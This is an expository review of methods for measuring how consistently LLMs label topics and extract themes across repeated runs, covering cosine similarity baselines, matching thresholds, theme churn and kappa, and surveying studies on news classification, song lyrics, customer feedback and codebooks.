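$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two embeddings, and the bottom is the embeddings' lengths multiplied together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study in human-robot interaction, uses the same formula to compare the LLM and human labels for every utterance, and reports the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each theme.

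*DRAGON* (2026), which presents a program for sorting software projects by topic, reports the cosines between some of its label names:

| Labels | Cosine |
|---|---|
| debugger, debugging | 0.91 |
| deep learning, deep neural network | 0.87 |
| data visualization, visualization | 0.86 |
| front end, back end | 0.76 |
| data, data structure | 0.70 |
| video game development, game | 0.48 |

"Debugger" and "debugging" are rewordings of each other, like the biology pair, and get the highest score. "Front end" and "back end" are more like the gun pair. The front end is the part of an application that users see, the back end is the part that runs behind it, and a project on one is often not about the other. Yet their cosine similarity is far higher than that of "video game development" and "game", which could easily be two names for the same group of projects. Any cut-off low enough to treat the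 game labels as equivalent also treats "front end" and "back end" as equivalent.

Embeddings can give opposites a high similarity score because they are learned from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites often occur in the same contexts. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025) gives the example of "doctor" and "patient", which have a high similarity because they often appear together, although confusing them in a medical task would be an error. "Gun control" and "gun rights" also appear in the same articles.

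Cosine similarity can miss a reversal of meaning in longer texts. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research funding gave a cosine of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98. This matters for theme extraction, where the tester can compare either the short names of themes or their descriptions. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) compares descriptions, which contain more information. Bagal and colleagues compare only names, reasoning that a summary can change while the category stays the same.

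Lexical and semantic measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same labels. Kozlowski and colleagues found that one-word labels were slightly more stable over 20 runs than labels of up to three words when they counted distinct labels, but the longer labels were generally more alike by cosine similarity. A one-word label has fewer possible wordings, but a change from "carbon" to "ecosystem" replaces the whole label, while longer labels can vary in wording and still overlap in meaning.

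### Why a cosine of 0.8 means little by itself

The scale of a cosine depends on the embedding model, or encoder. Encoders crowd texts into a narrow part of the available space, so even unrelated texts, which should in principle have a cosine near 0, can score highly. How high they score differs between encoders.

In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared cosines from six widely used encoders with human similarity ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for 1,379 pairs of sentences. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. People rated 24.5 percent of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while the share with a cosine that high ranged from 17.5 to 84.5 percent, depending on the encoder. All six nevertheless put the pairs in much the same order as the human raters, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1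 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. A cosine is therefore fairly good evidence that one pair is more alike than another, but poor evidence of how alike either pair is.

Topic labels are also hard to compare because labels for clusters from one field are all short noun phrases with shared vocabulary and phrasing. They tend to resemble one another whether or not they name the same topic. Murray and colleagues compared sets of labels with a measure they call label-shift, which, despite its name, is higher when labels are more alike. For two sets of labels for the same clusters, it is the average cosine between the two labels of each cluster. They applied it to four fields of research, comparing prompts with different information and models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Every comparison scored between 0.917 and 0.975, even when one prompt contained only the titles of three prominent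 papers and the other also contained key terms and journal names.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that label-shift is hard to interpret by itself, so they compared it with the ordinary variation between ten runs of one prompt. They expressed the difference as a Z-score, in units of the normal spread, and took −1.645 as a rough threshold for a real change. In plant biology, removing the instruction to act as a librarian gave a label-shift of 0.969 and a Z-score of −0.27, so the labels changed about as much as they do between repeated runs. Using only paper titles gave 0.920 and −2.02, which indicates a clear change even though the average cosine was only about 0.05 lower.

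### The different-topic baseline

Comparing with repeated runs shows what the cosine looks like when nothing has changed. The tester also needs to know what it looks like when the topics are different, and the labels themselves provide this. Take two runs that each name the same 100 clusters. They give 100 pairs in which both labels belong to the same cluster, and 9,900 in which a label from one run meets a label for a different cluster from the other run. Let *W* be the average cosine of the same-cluster pairs and *B* the average of the different-cluster pairs. The adjusted score is

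$$\frac{W - B}{1 - B}$$

The adjusted score is 1 when labels for the same cluster are identical and 0 when they are no more alike than labels for different clusters. As an invented example, suppose one encoder gives an average similarity of 0.95 for labels within a cluster (*W*) and 0.85 for labels from different clusters (*B*). The adjusted score is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. If another encoder gives the same labels a *W* of 0.80 and a *B* of 0.20, the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The first encoder has the higher *W* but the lower adjusted score because most of its *W* comes from the encoder and the field.

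The baseline also shows when labels are consistent because they are vague. A model that labels every cluster "biology" has a *W* of 1 however many times it is run. But its *B* is also 1, so its adjusted score is 0 divided by 0. This undefined score is appropriate because the labels don't distinguish between clusters.

Averages can hide labels that fail to distinguish neighbouring topics. A label for a cluster on forest carbon may be far from most other labels in a biology collection but almost indistinguishable from the label for soil carbon. A stricter test is to check, for each label in one run, whether the most similar label in the other run belongs to the same cluster, and to report the proportion for which it does. This requires no scale, only the ordering of similarities, which encoders get mostly right. Murray and colleagues use a similar rule to catch vague labels while generating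 them. They embed each label and a sentence summarising each cluster's characteristics, and have the model write a new label if the old one is closer to another cluster's summary than to its own.

Other studies set the zero point differently. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) notes that cosines average about 0.5 with some encoders and near 0 with others, so it subtracts the cosine between each topic description and an empty text. This corrects for the encoder but not for the similarity among labels from the same field. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) scores a topic's top ten words against one another and shifts the scale so that topics made of random words score zero. Random words are easy to beat, so the other labels from the same collection are a stricter baseline for judging whether labels are consistent.

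### From a score to "same" or "different"

To count how many runs gave a cluster the same name, or how many themes recurred from one run to the next, the tester sets a threshold and treats two labels as the same if their similarity score is above it. Bagal and colleagues used a cosine similarity of 0.82 with one of OpenAI's encoders, and found that their instability figures changed considerably when they moved the threshold. Because encoders differ so much, the 0.82 figure is meaningless with any other encoder.

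One way to choose a threshold is to collect human ratings for some pairs and translate the cosine into the human scale. Tacheny did this with an S-shaped curve,

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where *s* is the cosine and the program chooses *a* and *b* separately for each encoder so that *g*(*s*) comes as close as possible to the ratings of 5,749 sentence pairs. The curve always rises, so it never reverses the order of two pairs. Before this step, the proportion of pairs above 0.8 that people also rated at least 0.8 ran from 29.0 to 73.4 percent across the six encoders. Afterwards it was between 80.3 and 85.0 percent for all of them. The translated values no longer matched human ratings on two other datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, so someone who works with topic labels should collect ratings of topic labels.

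It takes less work to set the threshold from the different-topic pairs, at the score that only 1 percent of them exceed. This controls how often different topics pass as the same, but not how often rewordings of the same topic fail to match. One percent may also be too lenient when the lists are long. Two runs with the same ten themes produce 90 different-topic pairs, so on average nearly one of them would pass by mistake. Whatever the method, it's worth repeating the analysis at several thresholds. *LLM-TA* (2025), a study of interviews with parents of children with heart disease, chose its threshold after such a check and used it for every method it compared.

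A threshold can also produce contradictions. "Heart disease" may be close enough to "cardiology" to count as the same label, and "cardiology" close enough to "cardiac surgery", while "heart disease" and "cardiac surgery" are not close enough to each other. Grouping labels by chains of close pairs would put all three together. Scoring every pair of runs separately avoids this problem because it doesn't require counting distinct meanings.

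### Matching lists of themes

In theme extraction, the tester must pair up the themes in two lists before comparing them. *Position* (2025), a paper on analysing clinical interviews, points out that such lists only partly overlap. One theme from an LLM may cover several human themes, and some human themes may have no counterpart.

A simple approach is to match each theme to its closest counterpart in the other list and average the cosine similarities. *Auto-TA* does this in both directions. Several themes can share the same counterpart, however. If one run lists "wrong charges", "slow refunds" and "late fees" and the other has only "billing problems", all three may match it closely. The average calculated from the first list would then be high, even though the second list lacks most of the detail.

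One-to-one matching lets each theme have at most one partner. Bagal and colleagues embed all the theme names, discard every pair below the similarity threshold, and then choose the set of pairs that matches the most themes, breaking ties by highest total similarity. Choosing the whole set at once can match more themes than pairing the closest themes first. Suppose one run lists "late deliveries" and "courier complaints", and another lists "delivery problems" and "slow shipping". "Late deliveries" is close enough to both themes in the other list, and "late deliveries" and "delivery problems" are the closest pair overall. "Courier complaints" is close enough only to "delivery problems". Pairing the closest themes first joins "late deliveries" with "delivery problems" and leaves the other two without partners. Choosing the whole set at once joins "late deliveries" with "slow shipping" and "courier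 complaints" with "delivery problems", so every theme has a partner.

With *M* matched pairs and lists of $K_i$ and $K_j$ themes, theme churn is

$$1 - \frac{2M}{K_i + K_j}$$

In the delivery example, the poor matching gives a churn of 1 − 2/4, or 0.5, and the better one gives 0, so the matching program would have caused all of the apparent instability.

Once themes from two runs have been matched, the tester can compare their counts and rankings. For counts, Bagal and colleagues divide the difference by the larger count and average over matched themes. If "late delivery" has 120 records in one run and its partner "shipping problems" has 160 in the other, the disagreement is 40/160, or 0.25. For rankings, they use Kendall's tau, which compares the number of pairs of themes in the same order with the number in the opposite order. They rescale it so that 0 means the same order and 1 means a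 complete reversal. Three matched themes with two neighbours swapped score 0.33. Both figures cover only matched themes, so they can show little disagreement even when most of the list has changed. Bagal and colleagues therefore report how many pairs of runs each figure is based on.

When one list comes from people, *Position* recommends reporting the proportion of human themes that the LLM found, the proportion of LLM themes with a human counterpart, and how similar the LLM's themes are to one another. This similarity is high when a model pads its list by naming one theme several ways.

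### How well the scores follow human judgement

A similarity score is useful to the extent that people would agree with it. In *TopicTag*, Wanna, Solovyev and colleagues (2024) tested lexical measures and BERTScore on topic labels. They divided more than 34,000 abstracts about knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) into 28 topics, wrote a reference label for each topic, and had several LLMs label the same topics. Seven of the researchers then rated the relevance of about 160 of the LLM labels from 1 to 5.

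ROUGE-L did best, but it accounted for an average of only 14 percent of the variation in the ratings. BERTScore accounted for 4 to 16 percent, depending on the group of raters, and the researchers left out BLEU because its signal was so weak. In two of their examples, Jaccard gives the worse label the higher score. For the reference "Graph Embeddings", a model wrote "Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification", which was rated 4 and has a Jaccard score of 0.14. For "Knowledge Base Construction", it wrote "Construction Project Management", which was rated 2 because it is about a different industry, yet has a Jaccard score of 0.20.

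The weak correlations are partly due to the ratings. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, with kappas between 0.37 and 0.46, and no automatic score can closely follow inconsistent ratings. The raters were also judging whether a label suited the topic, and a label can do that without resembling the reference. *TopicTag* is strong evidence against grading a label's quality by its similarity to a single reference, but weaker evidence about whether these measures can detect that two runs produced the same label.

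In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) put 100 prompts to three open models, ten times each, and asked 2,976 people to rate how similar in meaning pairs of answers to the same prompt were. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged the ratings after dropping the highest and lowest. Across all pairs, the rank correlations with the human ratings were 0.71 for BERTScore, 0.73 for ROUGE, 0.74 for BLEU and 0.75 for the cosine of sentence embeddings.

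Embeddings were barely better than counting shared words, probably because answers to the same question repeat much of its vocabulary, as repeated labels for one cluster do. The results also depended heavily on the material. For Llama's answers to questions about a short story, the cosine reached 0.91. On requests that real users had sent to chatbots, no measure exceeded 0.70 for any model, and some fell to about 0.5. Averaging over all ten answers to a prompt raised the best correlations to about 0.8. These figures probably overstate how well lexical measures work on topic labels, because the answers averaged 53 tokens and a two-word label has far fewer words to compare.

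A newer option is to ask an LLM whether two labels mean the same thing. Karakkaparambil James (2026), in *When Lexical Change Misleads*, tested a version of this on topic models that follow a subject over time. A topic about digital technology, for example, may start with "desktop", "software" and "internet" and end with "smartphone", "app" and "cloud". GPT-5.5 described the early and late word lists of 120 topics and rated how similar the two themes were. It was told not to penalise a change of vocabulary alone. Three people answered the same question.

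The rank correlation between GPT-5.5 and the human raters was 0.48 overall. It was 0.56 for the topics whose vocabulary had changed least and 0.29 for those whose vocabulary had changed most, a correlation weak enough to be due to chance. This is a problem because a judge of meaning is most needed when the words differ. Heavily changed topics may be ambiguous for people as well as for models. The correlation ranged from −0.19 to 0.72 depending on the topic model and the collection.

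The study also tested coherence, a traditional score based on how often a topic's leading words occur together. Its correlation with human ratings of coherence ranged from −0.26 to 0.61 across the same six combinations. The two scores measure different things, so these correlations do not show which is better. Neither was reliable enough to use on a new collection without checking it against human ratings. Each combination had only 20 topics, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

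### Choosing a measure

When labels come from a fixed list, exact match is enough, and partial credit for near misses would hide the errors that matter. If a hospital sorts messages into "doctor" and "patient", for example, a score that treats the two labels as similar would understate the error of confusing them. The correction for chance can start from the share of label pairs that match exactly.

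When a model names topics freely, the share of identical labels is a useful lower bound on consistency. The cosine, adjusted with the different-topic baseline, shows how much of the remaining variation is only rewording. Reading the pairs with the lowest cosines helps, as does reading some pairs with high cosines but different words, because "gun control" and "gun rights" would score high despite their different meanings. Edit distance is a quick way to find plurals and spelling variants before any of this. ROUGE and BLEU are better suited to paragraph-length summaries than to short labels.

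The same applies when comparing with a person's label, except that several reference labels are better than one. Alokaili and colleagues compare a model's label with a set of approved labels and keep the best score, which avoids penalising the model for choosing a different good label. If several people label each item, Krippendorff's alpha can use one minus the similarity as its measure of disagreement.

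Comparing two runs of theme extraction requires matching their themes one to one, then measuring churn, and then measuring differences in counts and rankings among the matched themes. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* uses two measures for each pair of runs, a kappa for whether the same themes are present and a cosine for how similar their descriptions are. Keeping them separate is sensible because a run that drops half the themes and a run that rewords all of them could otherwise get the same score.

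## How much LLM labels change from run to run

Studies of repeated labelling measure consistency in different ways, so readers can rarely compare their figures. Some count the names that a cluster receives, some give a kappa or an alpha, and some give the share of themes that do not reappear. The most informative comparisons come from single studies that change the task but keep the same texts and measure. Across studies, the rough pattern is that LLMs usually give the same labels across runs when they choose from a short, well-defined list, but often return different themes when they have to find the themes themselves.

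### Free naming

In August 2024, Kozlowski and colleagues had Flan, GPT-4 mini and GPT-4o each name about 104 clusters 20 times with a one-word limit and 20 times with a three-word limit.

Flan's labels changed least, largely because it reused a few names across many clusters. A model that had only 40 names for 104 clusters, but gave each cluster the same name in every run, would get the best possible stability score even though at least 64 clusters would repeat another cluster's name. Flan also tended to write one word when the prompt allowed three, which leaves less room for rewording. It labelled the earthworm cluster "earthworm" under both word limits.

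On the researchers' quality scale, where a usable label scores at least 3, flan scored poorly under both prompts. The GPT models' one-word labels scored slightly below 3, and their longer labels scored well. Flan was the most stable of the three models, so a tester who looked only at stability would have chosen the worst labeller.

The two GPT models are a better guide, because neither reused a small set of names. Their labels were similar, and more so when both models had the same word limit, so some of the difference between any two sets of labels comes from the prompt. Kozlowski and colleagues show their stability results as charts without averages, so they rank the models but don't report how often a GPT label changed. They also varied the temperature for GPT-4 mini and flan, using the longer prompt, and again published only charts. They recommend the GPT models at the default temperature.

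Repeating the task was cheap. Twenty runs of both prompts produced 4,160 labels per model, and OpenAI charged $3.19 for GPT-4o and $0.11 for GPT-4 mini.

Some studies check stability by reading the labels. Beauté, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)*, studied 407 written reports from visitors to the Dreamachine, an installation where people lie with their eyes closed under flickering light and listen to music. They split the reports into sentences and clustered these into 12 topics for the flickering version and seven for a version with steady coloured light. Llama-3-8B then named each topic from its keywords and some typical sentences. The researchers repeated the naming and concluded that only the wording changed, as in "Imagery" for "Visuals". They do not report how many times they repeated it or give a measure of how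 similar the labels were.

A wording change that seems harmless in one label can matter when readers see all the labels together. In the steady-light version, Llama named one topic "Phenomenology of visual perception in closed eyes" and another "Imagery and perception of aquatic environments". People reported colours and patterns in the first and underwater scenes in the second. If "imagery" and "visuals" are interchangeable, a shorter label for either topic could fit both.

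Beauté and colleagues tested the stability of their clusters by repeating the clustering 100 times on random samples of 80 percent of the sentences and comparing the centre of each new cluster with its closest original. The average cosine was 0.94 for the flickering version and 0.93 for the other. But two topics with very different names, "Nostalgic memory recall phenomenon" in one version and "Spiritual experiences of connection and self-discovery" in the other, had a cosine of 0.92, so 0.94 is weak evidence that the same topic came back. The test gives no evidence about whether the names are consistent, because it did not involve the LLM.

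### Choosing from a fixed list

The best evidence on fixed lists of topics comes from *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024). GPT-4o sorted news articles in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian into 17 topics from a standard that news agencies use, such as "sport" and "economy, business and finance". GPT-4o and a human annotator each labelled 339 of the articles twice, without seeing their earlier labels. GPT-4o was more consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.934 between its two rounds, compared with 0.796 for the human.

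The researchers had spread these articles about evenly over the topics, so two random labels would match only about 6 percent of the time. An alpha of 0.934 therefore means that roughly 21 of the 339 labels changed, and an alpha of 0.796 means that roughly 65 did. The human agreed with their own earlier labels only a little more than with a second annotator's (alpha of 0.728), which suggests that many of the changes came from articles that fit more than one topic. For instance, a report on sales of a new phone could go under business or technology.

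Average accuracy can stay steady even when individual labels change. In three runs on the full test set of 1,129 articles, GPT-4o matched the human label about 72 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If about one label in 16 changes between runs, as on the smaller set, roughly as many labels must change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Overall scores can also change from run to run. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) had three models label messages from software communities, looking for signs that people felt able to speak up. It ran every combination of model and prompt ten times and calculated a kappa for each run. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ten kappas ranged from 0.363 to 0.468, so a single run could have produced either figure. Adding several worked examples to the prompt cut the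 standard deviation of Claude Haiku's kappa from 0.018 to 0.011, but made little difference to the variation for Gemini or DeepSeek-Chat.

#### Changing the task

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, compared the effect of repeating a task with the effect of redesigning it. Seven LLMs judged whether each of 3,000 tweets contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech. The researchers wrote 12 reasonable versions of the task, which differed in whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state its confidence. Each model did each version three times.

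The median kappa between identical runs was 0.91, compared with 0.76 when the same model did a different version of the task. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was much less consistent than the rest, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.80 across identical runs.

Reiter and colleagues also calculated how variation in labels affects an estimate of how common offensive language is. With 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. Adding the variation between identical runs raises the margin to 1.6 points, adding the variation between versions of the task raises it to 11.1, and adding the choice of model raises it to 12.8. For hate speech, the estimated share ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent, depending on the model and the version. Repeating one version three times would have revealed almost none of this uncertainty.

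A model's confidence scores were better at predicting whether it would repeat its own label than whether people would agree with it. Asking for the scores also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets marked as offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowering the share marked as hate speech by 1 percentage point.

In this study, putting six tweets in a prompt lowered the share marked as offensive by 5.9 percentage points. Topic labels may be less sensitive to task design than these yes-or-no judgements about tone, but people labelling topics also commonly put several texts in one prompt to save money.

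#### More to decide in each label

*A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (Smith, Ho and Laux, 2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to label the narrator of each song in each of three rounds. The models judged whether the narrator has high or low self-esteem, has high or low self-control, seeks belonging, and seeks recognition. The four answers can be scored separately or as one combined label with 16 possible categories.

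| What the label covers | Lowest kappa among the five models | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem only | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Recognition only | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| All four answers together | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The combined label is less stable because it changes whenever any of the four answers changes. If each answer stayed the same 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would stay the same only 66 percent of the time. A topic label that combines a subject, a place and a type of document is less stable for the same reason.

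The number of options does not fully explain the differences in consistency. The models were less consistent on the two-way question about recognition than GPT-4o was on 17 news topics. The two studies used different texts, models and instructions. Kuzman and Ljubešić described each topic in the prompt, with examples of what it covers, while the lyrics prompt only named the four traits. Self-esteem may also be easier to find in a song than a wish for recognition.

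In the lyrics study, Smith and colleagues planned to label 69,130 songs in each round, but by August 2026 they had lost 53,538 of GPT-4o mini's answers from the third round. They generated those answers again with the same dated version of the model, more than a year after the original runs. The kappas for GPT-4o mini therefore reflect both ordinary run-to-run variation and any changes in how OpenAI served the model in the meantime.

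#### One expert and three models

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* has the widest gap in run-to-run consistency between models and a person. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each read three Sumerian myths ten times, and one expert read them three times. In each reading, they divided the myth into segments and gave each segment one of seven plot functions, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". The labels' kappa between readings of the same myth was 0.50 to 0.85 for the models, depending on the myth and the model, and 0.17 to 0.29 for the expert.

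The expert had designed the categories, so unfamiliarity with them does not explain the low score. The expert's readings also had much in common. The boundaries between segments were fairly stable, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, and in two of the myths the expert tended to go through much the same functions each time but begin them one step earlier or later. In *Inanna's Descent*, the functions began one step apart 30 times, against 12 expected by chance, and at the same place only eight times. Kappa compares labels line by line, so it counts every line in a shifted passage as a disagreement even when the order of events is the same.

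The two sets of kappas are not directly comparable because the expert's readings were months apart and the models' runs were not. The news study found a smaller gap in the same direction. Both results are compatible with LLMs labelling more consistently than people, but in each study only one person repeated the labelling. Plot functions also require interpretation, and the readers received only the functions' names, so most topic labels should be easier to repeat.

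### Extracting themes

The least consistent results come from theme extraction. Bagal and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 customer-support records and asked for the top five reasons for giving feedback, the top three pain points, and the top feature requests. They asked each question ten times. Their main measure is theme churn, the share of themes in two runs that have no counterpart in the other run.

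| Model | Theme churn | Valid answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.616 | 29 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.657 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.669 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.706 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.715 | 28 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.817 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.854 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.877 | 30 |

Even the most stable model repeated fewer than two in five of its themes from one run to the next. Gemini, the least stable, repeated about one in eight, even though all 30 of its answers were usable.

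Small differences between models in the table mean little. In their next experiment, Bagal and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 the same questions about the same 100 records again, one request at a time, and got a churn of 0.552 instead of 0.616. The gap between Fable and GLM in the table is smaller than this difference, while the gap between Fable and Gemini is four times as large.

Agreement on order and counts looks much better, but these comparisons cover only matched themes. Fable's matched themes were always in the same order, but in the 100-record follow-up only 91 of the 135 pairs of runs had the two matched themes needed to compare order. The counts of matched themes differed by about 8 to 25 percent on average, depending on the model.

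#### Larger collections and stricter matching

Bagal and colleagues next tested Fable on 1,000 and 5,000 records. They also recalculated churn at several cosine thresholds without generating any new answers.

| Records | Threshold 0.76 | Threshold 0.82 (main analysis) | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.357 | 0.552 | 0.812 |
| 1,000 | 0.439 | 0.623 | 0.814 |
| 5,000 | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.889 |

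Churn rises with the size of the collection at every threshold, but the evidence for the rise is not strong. At the main threshold, the 95 percent intervals for 100 and 1,000 records overlap (0.49 to 0.62 and 0.53 to 0.71). At the strictest threshold, these two collections have almost the same churn. With 5,000 records, only three of the five answers to each question were valid, and the interval runs from 0.20 to 1.00. A rise is plausible because a larger collection probably offers more candidates for the top five.

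The threshold for counting two names as the same affects churn more than the size of the collection does. For the same answers about 100 records, churn is 0.36 or 0.81 depending on the threshold. Without human judgements of which names mean the same thing, these figures are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how many themes actually changed.

#### How a study found kappas near 0.9

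*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* reports far more consistent themes. It used one interview with a therapist about combining art therapy with ketamine treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each analysed the transcript six times at a temperature of 0.7. The average kappa between runs was 0.907 for Gemini, 0.853 for GPT-4o and 0.842 for Claude, which the paper describes as almost perfect agreement.

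The same paper lists consensus themes, meaning those that appeared in at least three of a model's six runs. Two of Gemini's six consensus themes appeared in five runs, one in four, and three in only three. "Group work and collective unburdening", for example, appeared in three, so a single run would have had an even chance of missing it. Differences this large seem hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.907.

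The paper describes a kappa for whether each pair of runs includes the same themes, and we can estimate it from the published counts. Two runs agree on a theme if both include it or both leave it out. Six runs make 15 pairs. Ten of those pairs agree on a theme found in five runs, seven on a theme found in four, and six on a theme found in three. Gemini's six themes give 10 + 10 + 7 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 45 agreements out of 90, or 50 percent. The themes were present 23 times out of a possible 36, and runs that included themes at random at that rate would agree about 54 percent of the time, so kappa is slightly below zero.

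| Model | Reported average cosine | Twice the cosine minus 1 | Reported kappa | Kappa estimated from the theme counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.953 | 0.906 | 0.907 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.926 | 0.852 | 0.853 | −0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.921 | 0.842 | 0.842 | −0.06 |

The third and fourth columns suggest where the high values came from. For all three models, the reported kappa is twice the average cosine, minus 1, to within rounding. The kappa formula gives this result if the cosine is used as observed agreement and chance agreement is set at one half. If the program works this way, the kappa only restates the cosine on another scale and contains no information about which themes recurred.

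The cosine compares descriptions of themes that all come from the same interview about art, ketamine and therapy. Descriptions of different themes would probably score highly too, but the paper has no different-topic baseline to show how highly. The paper also treats a correlation of 0.97 between kappa and cosine as support for using cosines, but two measures calculated from the same number would correlate closely even if neither was any good.

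The estimates in the last column leave out every theme that appeared in only one or two runs, because the paper does not list them. Including them would raise kappa a little, since a rare theme is absent from both runs in most pairs. For example, if Gemini had produced ten more themes that each appeared once, its kappa would be about 0.12. None of these values is precise, because there are so few themes.

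Theme churn is easier to interpret here because it ignores themes that both runs omit. On average, two Gemini runs shared 2.3 of the 3.8 consensus themes each found, which gives a churn of about 0.39, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for Claude. Including rare themes would raise all three figures. These figures are lower than those Bagal and colleagues found, partly because the program matched descriptions at a looser cosine threshold of 0.70 and partly because a single interview offers fewer themes than a set of customer records. Claude has the lowest reported kappa but also the lowest churn, so the two measures rank the models differently.

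### Working from a stored taxonomy

Bagal and colleagues also tested a way to make theme extraction more stable. Their system sorts each record into a theme and subtheme before anyone asks a question, and stores the themes and record labels as a taxonomy. To answer a question, an LLM then looks up the relevant themes and counts and writes the answer from them.

One experiment tested how much the taxonomy matters by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 records in three set-ups, with ten runs for each question. In the simplest, the model read all the records in one request. In another, it read 100 records in each of ten requests and combined the results in an eleventh. In the last, it worked from the stored taxonomy.

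| Set-up | Reasons for feedback | Pain points | Feature requests | Average churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records in one request | 0.756 | 0.719 | 0.820 | 0.765 |
| Ten batches, then a summary | 0.689 | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.841 |
| Stored taxonomy | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.126 | 0.104 |

The stored taxonomy cut churn by 86 percent compared with a single request. Splitting the records into batches reduced churn for one question and increased it for the other two, so smaller requests do not explain the improvement. With batches, the model names themes separately for each one, and the final request has to merge ten lists that may not match.

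Improving the prompt had a much smaller effect. Bagal and colleagues tried three prompts for the set-ups without a taxonomy and kept the one with the lowest churn. That prompt told the model to use standard names, keep themes from overlapping and break ties by a fixed rule. The figures of 0.765 and 0.841 come from it.

In all 117 pairs of runs with the taxonomy, every matched theme had the same number of records, whereas the counts from a single request differed by an average of 24 percent. The stable counts are expected because the system reads them from stored labels instead of estimating them again. The records it cited as examples changed about as much as they did without the taxonomy, so the system can cite different evidence for the same theme in each run.

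The experiment used the same taxonomy throughout. It shows that answers are stable once a taxonomy exists, but Bagal and colleagues point out that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back. A record stored under the wrong theme would also be counted there in every run, so comparing runs would not reveal the mistake.

### Writing the list

There is less evidence on how much the list of categories itself varies. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) tested eight models on 668 workplace interviews, divided into six subject areas and 13,166 short passages. For each area, every model read the same 15 interviews and wrote a codebook, a list of categories with definitions, examples and rules for using them. Each model then labelled all the passages three times with its own codebooks and three times with those written by Claude Opus 4.8.

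The codebooks differed a good deal in how finely they divided topics. GPT-4.1 wrote 15 categories per area on average, while DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25. In one area, Opus had separate categories for working hours, the causes of heavy workloads, protected time and stress, while GPT-4.1 covered workload with three broader ones. Someone using GPT-4.1's codebook could not count complaints about stress separately, however consistently the model applied it.

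When models labelled with a codebook, their consistency from run to run depended little on which model had written it. Average alpha across the three runs was between 0.76 and 0.92 when models used their own codebooks, and between 0.78 and 0.91 when they used the one from Opus. Agreement between different models using the same codebook was lower, at 0.66 to 0.72 depending on the subject area. Evidently, models interpreted the same definitions and rules differently, but each did so fairly consistently from run to run.

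Alpha probably overstates the agreement between runs somewhat here. A passage could have several categories or none, and alpha counts two empty answers as full agreement. When the models used their own codebooks, they left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages without a category. Some of those blanks were answers the model failed to return, so an omission in two runs could count as agreement.

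Tamme and colleagues had each model write its codebook only once per area, so some of the difference between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek could be run-to-run variation. Checking this would require a second codebook from each model. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), where SE stands for software engineering, tested run-to-run variation more directly by generating taxonomies five times and measuring how closely each matched one written by people. The match varied less with CLIMB, which the study attributes to the method grouping texts by their embeddings and making fewer LLM calls. This finding and the extra churn from ten batches and a summary both suggest that each additional LLM call is another chance for the result to change.

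### Consistency and the number of decisions

The models in these studies were most consistent when they were given a fixed set of clearly described categories. GPT-4o changed about 6 percent of its news labels when it chose from 17 described topics. In the lyrics study, consistency fell when a label combined several judgements. In theme extraction, the model has to decide which subjects exist, how broad each one is, what to call them and which belong in the top five. A change in any of these decisions can change the list, which is why a frontier model can repeat most of its labels in one task and change most of its themes in another.

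Free naming falls between the two because the clusters already define the topics. Its true position is uncertain because neither Kozlowski and colleagues nor Beauté and colleagues report how often a name changed in meaning.

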